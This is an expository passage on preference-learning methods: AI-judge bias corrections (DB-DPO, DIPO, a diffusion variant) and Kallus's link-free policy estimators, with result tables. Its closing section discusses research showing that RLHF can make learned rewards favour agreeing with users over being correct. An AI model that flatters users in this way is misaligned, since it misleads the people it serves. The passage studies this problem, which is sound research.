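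The efficiency result applies to evaluating a fixed policy, not to learning one. It requires far more AI labels than human ones, accurate weights, and a judge whose probabilities converge to people's as the study grows. A judge with a lasting bias fails the last condition. With known response probabilities, the estimate would still be unbiased, but its variance would stay above the efficiency bound.

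### Experiments with deliberately biased judges

Xia and colleagues tested both methods on three tasks, with a different bias built into the judge for each.

- For film reviews, the judge picked the first response when the two had similar sentiment scores. It agreed with the trusted labels on 63.0% of pairs.
- For summaries of Reddit posts, it picked the longer summary whenever the lengths differed by more than 4.5 words. It agreed on 63.1%.
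- For dialogue, it picked the response that was clearly more probable under its own model. It agreed on 67.1%.

The trusted labels, which covered 20% of pairs by default, also came from models. A sentiment classifier provided them for reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 provided them in place of people on the other two tasks. The trained models had between 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters.

The table shows win rates against the starting model for reviews, the dataset's reference summaries for summarization, and the dataset's preferred responses for dialogue. The training did not use GPT-6 Luna. IPO is DIPO without the correction.

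| Method | Reviews | Summaries (Haiku) | Summaries (GPT) | Dialogue (Haiku) | Dialogue (GPT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, mixed labels | 83.1% | 71.8% | 71.9% | 57.0% | 53.8% |
| DB-DPO | 86.8% | 74.6% | 74.1% | 59.7% | 55.4% |
| DPO, all trusted labels | 89.9% | 81.6% | 77.2% | 64.5% | 58.9% |
| IPO, mixed labels | 70.2% | 65.6% | 67.7% | 58.8% | 54.7% |
| DIPO | 73.5% | 69.8% | 67.0% | 60.6% | 57.1% |
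| DIPO+ | 86.8% | 75.8% | 72.2% | 62.7% | 57.6% |
| IPO, all trusted labels | 89.5% | 78.3% | 77.2% | 63.6% | 59.1% |

DB-DPO beat DPO with mixed labels in every column. On reviews and the two columns judged by Haiku, it closed 29% to 55% of the gap to training on trusted labels alone. The gains for dialogue are uncertain because each of those win rates has a margin of error of 1.9 points, not counting differences between training runs.

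The evidence for DIPO is weaker. It was slightly worse than ordinary IPO on summaries judged by GPT, and with 30% trusted labels it was worse by more than 5 points. Clipping may be part of the reason, because it limits how much of the judge's bias the correction can remove. Xia and colleagues kept each weight between 0.8 and 1.25, so $\omega_i^{12}$ and $\omega_i^{21}$ could differ by at most 0.45.

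DIPO+ adds a second estimate of the same preference probability, based on trusted labels alone. This doubles the weight on preferences without changing the KL penalty, so the penalty is effectively half as strong. Xia and colleagues acknowledge this, and the weaker penalty may explain some of the large gain on reviews.

Reweighting had little effect. Setting the estimated ratio between the two sources of responses to 1 lowered DB-DPO's win rate on summaries from 74.6% to 74.0% with Haiku as the judge. The main comparisons don't include training on the trusted 20% alone, so they show that the correction is better than naive mixing but not that the AI labels helped.

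### The same correction for images

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) include that missing comparison in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, which covers models that generate images by gradually removing noise. Their loss uses AI labels for every pair and, for the pairs that people judged, adds the difference between the human-label and AI-label losses. They chose those pairs at random, so they know the probability that a pair has a human label, which serves as the propensity. The product of errors is then zero, so the learned model approaches the best one in its class even if the AI judge's bias never shrinks.

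The experiment used 5,000 image pairs from a public dataset, of which 1,250 had human labels. The model Qwen2.5-VL labelled the rest and agreed with people about 83% of the time. The table shows average scores for images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 on an automatic measure of human preference.

| Training labels | Score |
|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, mixed | 21.71 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, debiased | 21.91 |
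| 5,000 human | 21.88 |

Adding AI labels without the correction slightly lowered the score, and adding them with the correction raised it. The standard deviation across 15 random seeds was less than 0.02 for each method. On a second dataset, where the judge agreed with people about 93% of the time, the correction raised the score by only 0.02 over naive mixing.

About 20 human raters also compared images without knowing which method had produced them. Excluding ties, they had a modest preference for the debiased model over the naive mixture, choosing it 57.3% of the time for visual quality and 54.1% overall.

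The correction helped less when the model being trained supplied the AI labels. Such a model can overfit to the human labels used for the correction, a problem that cross-fitting prevents.

### What a wrong curve does to a policy

The link is the function that turns a reward difference into a choice probability. The Bradley–Terry model uses a logistic link. Suppose every choice also depends on something unrelated to the reward, such as a passing preference for one response's tone, which has the same effect as adding 1.5 to the reward of one of the two responses at random. If the choice probability is $\sigma(4u)$, a steep logistic function of the resulting difference $u$, people choose the better response 56% of the time when its actual reward is 1 higher and 94% when it is 2 higher.

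A developer who assumes the Bradley–Terry model would infer reward differences of 0.24 and 2.76 from these percentages. The second appears to be more than 11 times the first, although it is only twice as large.

This affects how the policy distributes its limited departure from the reference policy across prompts. Take two prompts, each with two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy. The responses differ in reward by 1 for the first prompt and by 2 for the second. Suppose the best policy chooses the better response 73% of the time for the first prompt and 88% for the second. With the same average KL divergence, a policy based on the inferred rewards would choose it 56% and 93% of the time. This policy hardly improves on the reference policy for the first prompt, and overall it loses about 8% of the possible gain in reward.

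### Choices as a single-index model

Kallus showed that a developer can learn the best policy without knowing the link. The target is the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose average divergence from the reference policy is at most $\kappa$. With KL divergence, this policy $\pi^*$ satisfies the relation that DPO uses: a response's reward is some number $\beta^*$ times the logarithm of $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. For any policy, define the index of a pair as

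$$t_\pi(x,a_1,a_2)=\log\frac{\pi(a_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(a_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_2\mid x)}.$$

The difference in reward is then $\beta^*t_{\pi^*}$, because the prompt's term cancels. If the true link is $\Phi$, people choose the first response with probability

$$\Phi\big(\beta^*t_{\pi^*}\big)=\Psi\big(t_{\pi^*}\big),\qquad \Psi(u)=\Phi(\beta^*u).$$

Econometricians call this a single-index model because the prompt and both responses affect the choice only through one number. DPO assumes that $\Psi$ is logistic, whereas Kallus requires only that $\Psi$ be increasing and that the policy class contain $\pi^*$.

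The recorded choices cannot determine the prompt's term or the scale of the rewards. Doubling all rewards and making the link half as steep leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The developer does not need the scale, because the divergence limit $\kappa$ fixes how far the policy should move. After training, the developer adjusts the policy's strength until its average divergence on a set of prompts equals $\kappa$.

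The relative sizes of the differences matter, but two responses per prompt are not enough to learn them when any increasing curve is possible. A third response helps because differences add up. Suppose people choose A over B 56% of the time, B over C 56% of the time, and A over C 94% of the time. The first two differences must be equal, and the third must be their sum. A 94% choice rate therefore corresponds to twice the difference of a 56% rate, whatever the curve's shape. In general, this argument requires pairs with a wide range of differences.

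### Estimating the policy without the link

Kallus proposes three ways to learn the policy. The first, PSPO, fits the best increasing curve for each candidate policy, then picks the policy and curve that make the recorded choices most probable. The learned policy approaches the best one as the data grow, but Kallus does not establish how fast, and the objective is rough and hard to optimise.

The second, OSPO, replaces the increasing curve with a smooth regression $\hat g_\pi$ of the choices on the policy's index. It maximises

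$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[Z_i\log\hat g_\pi(t_i)+(1-Z_i)\log\big(1-\hat g_\pi(t_i)\big)\Big],$$

where $t_i$ is the index of pair $i$ under $\pi$. This is where orthogonality enters, with the curve as the nuisance function. Changing the policy slightly changes each pair's index by some amount $\dot t$, and the regression adjusts at the same time. At the best policy, the net change in the predicted probability is

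$$\Psi'(t)\big(\dot t-\mathbb E[\dot t\mid t]\big).$$

The bracketed term averages to zero among pairs with the same index. An error in the curve is the same for all those pairs, so its first-order effect on the choice of policy also averages to zero.

The policy error is then at most of order

$$(1+\Gamma)\,\varrho_n+\Gamma\zeta+\zeta^2,$$

where $\zeta$ is the error in the curve and $\Gamma$ measures how quickly that error changes with the policy. For simple policy classes, $\varrho_n$ is about $1/\sqrt n$, apart from a logarithmic factor. If the curve is smooth enough, the terms with $\zeta$ are negligible. As with DB-DPO, the bound says little about long texts.

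OSPO can also learn the index with the wrong sign, because a regression can slope downwards as well as upwards. This would produce the worst policy instead of the best. The developer fixes this by checking whether the index and the choices are positively correlated.

The third method, RSPO, needs no curve. It compares pairs with other pairs and looks for a policy whose index is higher when the first response won than when it lost. Its guarantee can be much weaker than OSPO's. For one fairly complex class of policies, the error bound shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$ for OSPO and $n^{-1/12}$ for RSPO, so halving it takes 16 times as much data for OSPO and 4,096 times as much for RSPO.

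The exact ranking objective is a step function, so in practice Kallus minimises

$$\sum_{i,j}\log\big(1+e^{-s_i-s_j}\big),$$

where $s_i$ is the index with the winning response placed first. DPO uses $s_i$ alone. The new loss is easy to optimise, but its logistic form brings back some sensitivity to the link.

*Sign-SZPO* (2025) also allows an unknown link, for sequences of decisions. According to Kallus, it relies on comparing batches of trajectories.

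### Tests of the unknown link

Kallus first ran 1,000 simulations, each with 10 actions and 1,000 choices. Each choice favoured one of the two actions at random by an amount between 0 and 1.5, as in the example above. At zero, where the logistic link was correct, all methods did well. DPO and RSPO deteriorated as the amount grew. PSPO was less accurate overall, but its accuracy barely changed, and OSPO did best throughout.

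A test with Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, used 5,000 prompts and a reward model in place of people. DPO again got worse as the link moved away from the logistic curve, while the other methods were more robust. RSPO was the most stable of the three new methods. Kallus treats the result as qualitative because there were only four repetitions.

Both tests simulated choices using a single link, so the main assumption was true by design. It would fail if people judged some kinds of pairs, such as long technical answers, less reliably than others. It can also fail when people want different things, as in the earlier example where the more popular answer had the lower average reward, which no increasing link can produce.

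If the policy class doesn't contain the best policy, the three methods may converge to different policies. The theory gives no bound on how far these are from the best one.

### When people's choices are a poor guide

The methods protect against different errors. Pham and colleagues' method for images falls in the same column as DB-DPO.

| Problem | DB-DPO | DIPO | Unknown link |
|---|---|---|---|
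| The AI judge differs from people | corrects it using human labels | corrects it using human labels | no protection |
| Choices do not follow the Bradley–Terry curve | no protection | does not assume the curve | learns the policy if one curve fits all pairs |
| People sometimes choose at random | underestimates reward differences | moves every policy's value towards 0.5 | becomes part of the curve |
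| People favour flattering answers | no protection | no protection | no protection |

As with DRPO, systematic errors do more harm than random ones, because every method in the table treats the average human choice as correct. If people prefer flattery, DB-DPO and DIPO will restore that preference even when the AI judge's labels did not show it, and a method with an unknown link will count flattery as part of the reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that one form of labelling bias leads the learned reward to favour agreeing with the user over being correct.

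How often people reward agreement depends on the dataset. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that in 18,060 comparisons from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, people preferred the more agreeable response 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time. In Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries, people often penalised agreeable responses. A response may also agree with the user because the user is right, so the Helpful and Harmless result does not prove that people were rewarding flattery.

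Some labels may not express any stable preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites decades of survey research in which people answered questions on which they had no real opinion, or changed their answers when the wording changed. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators from preference data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

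Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking annotators the same question twice, in different sessions and with different wording. A developer could then remove or downweight unstable labels before using them for a correction. But these checks miss consistent misunderstandings. An annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give stable answers even if the developer meant something else.
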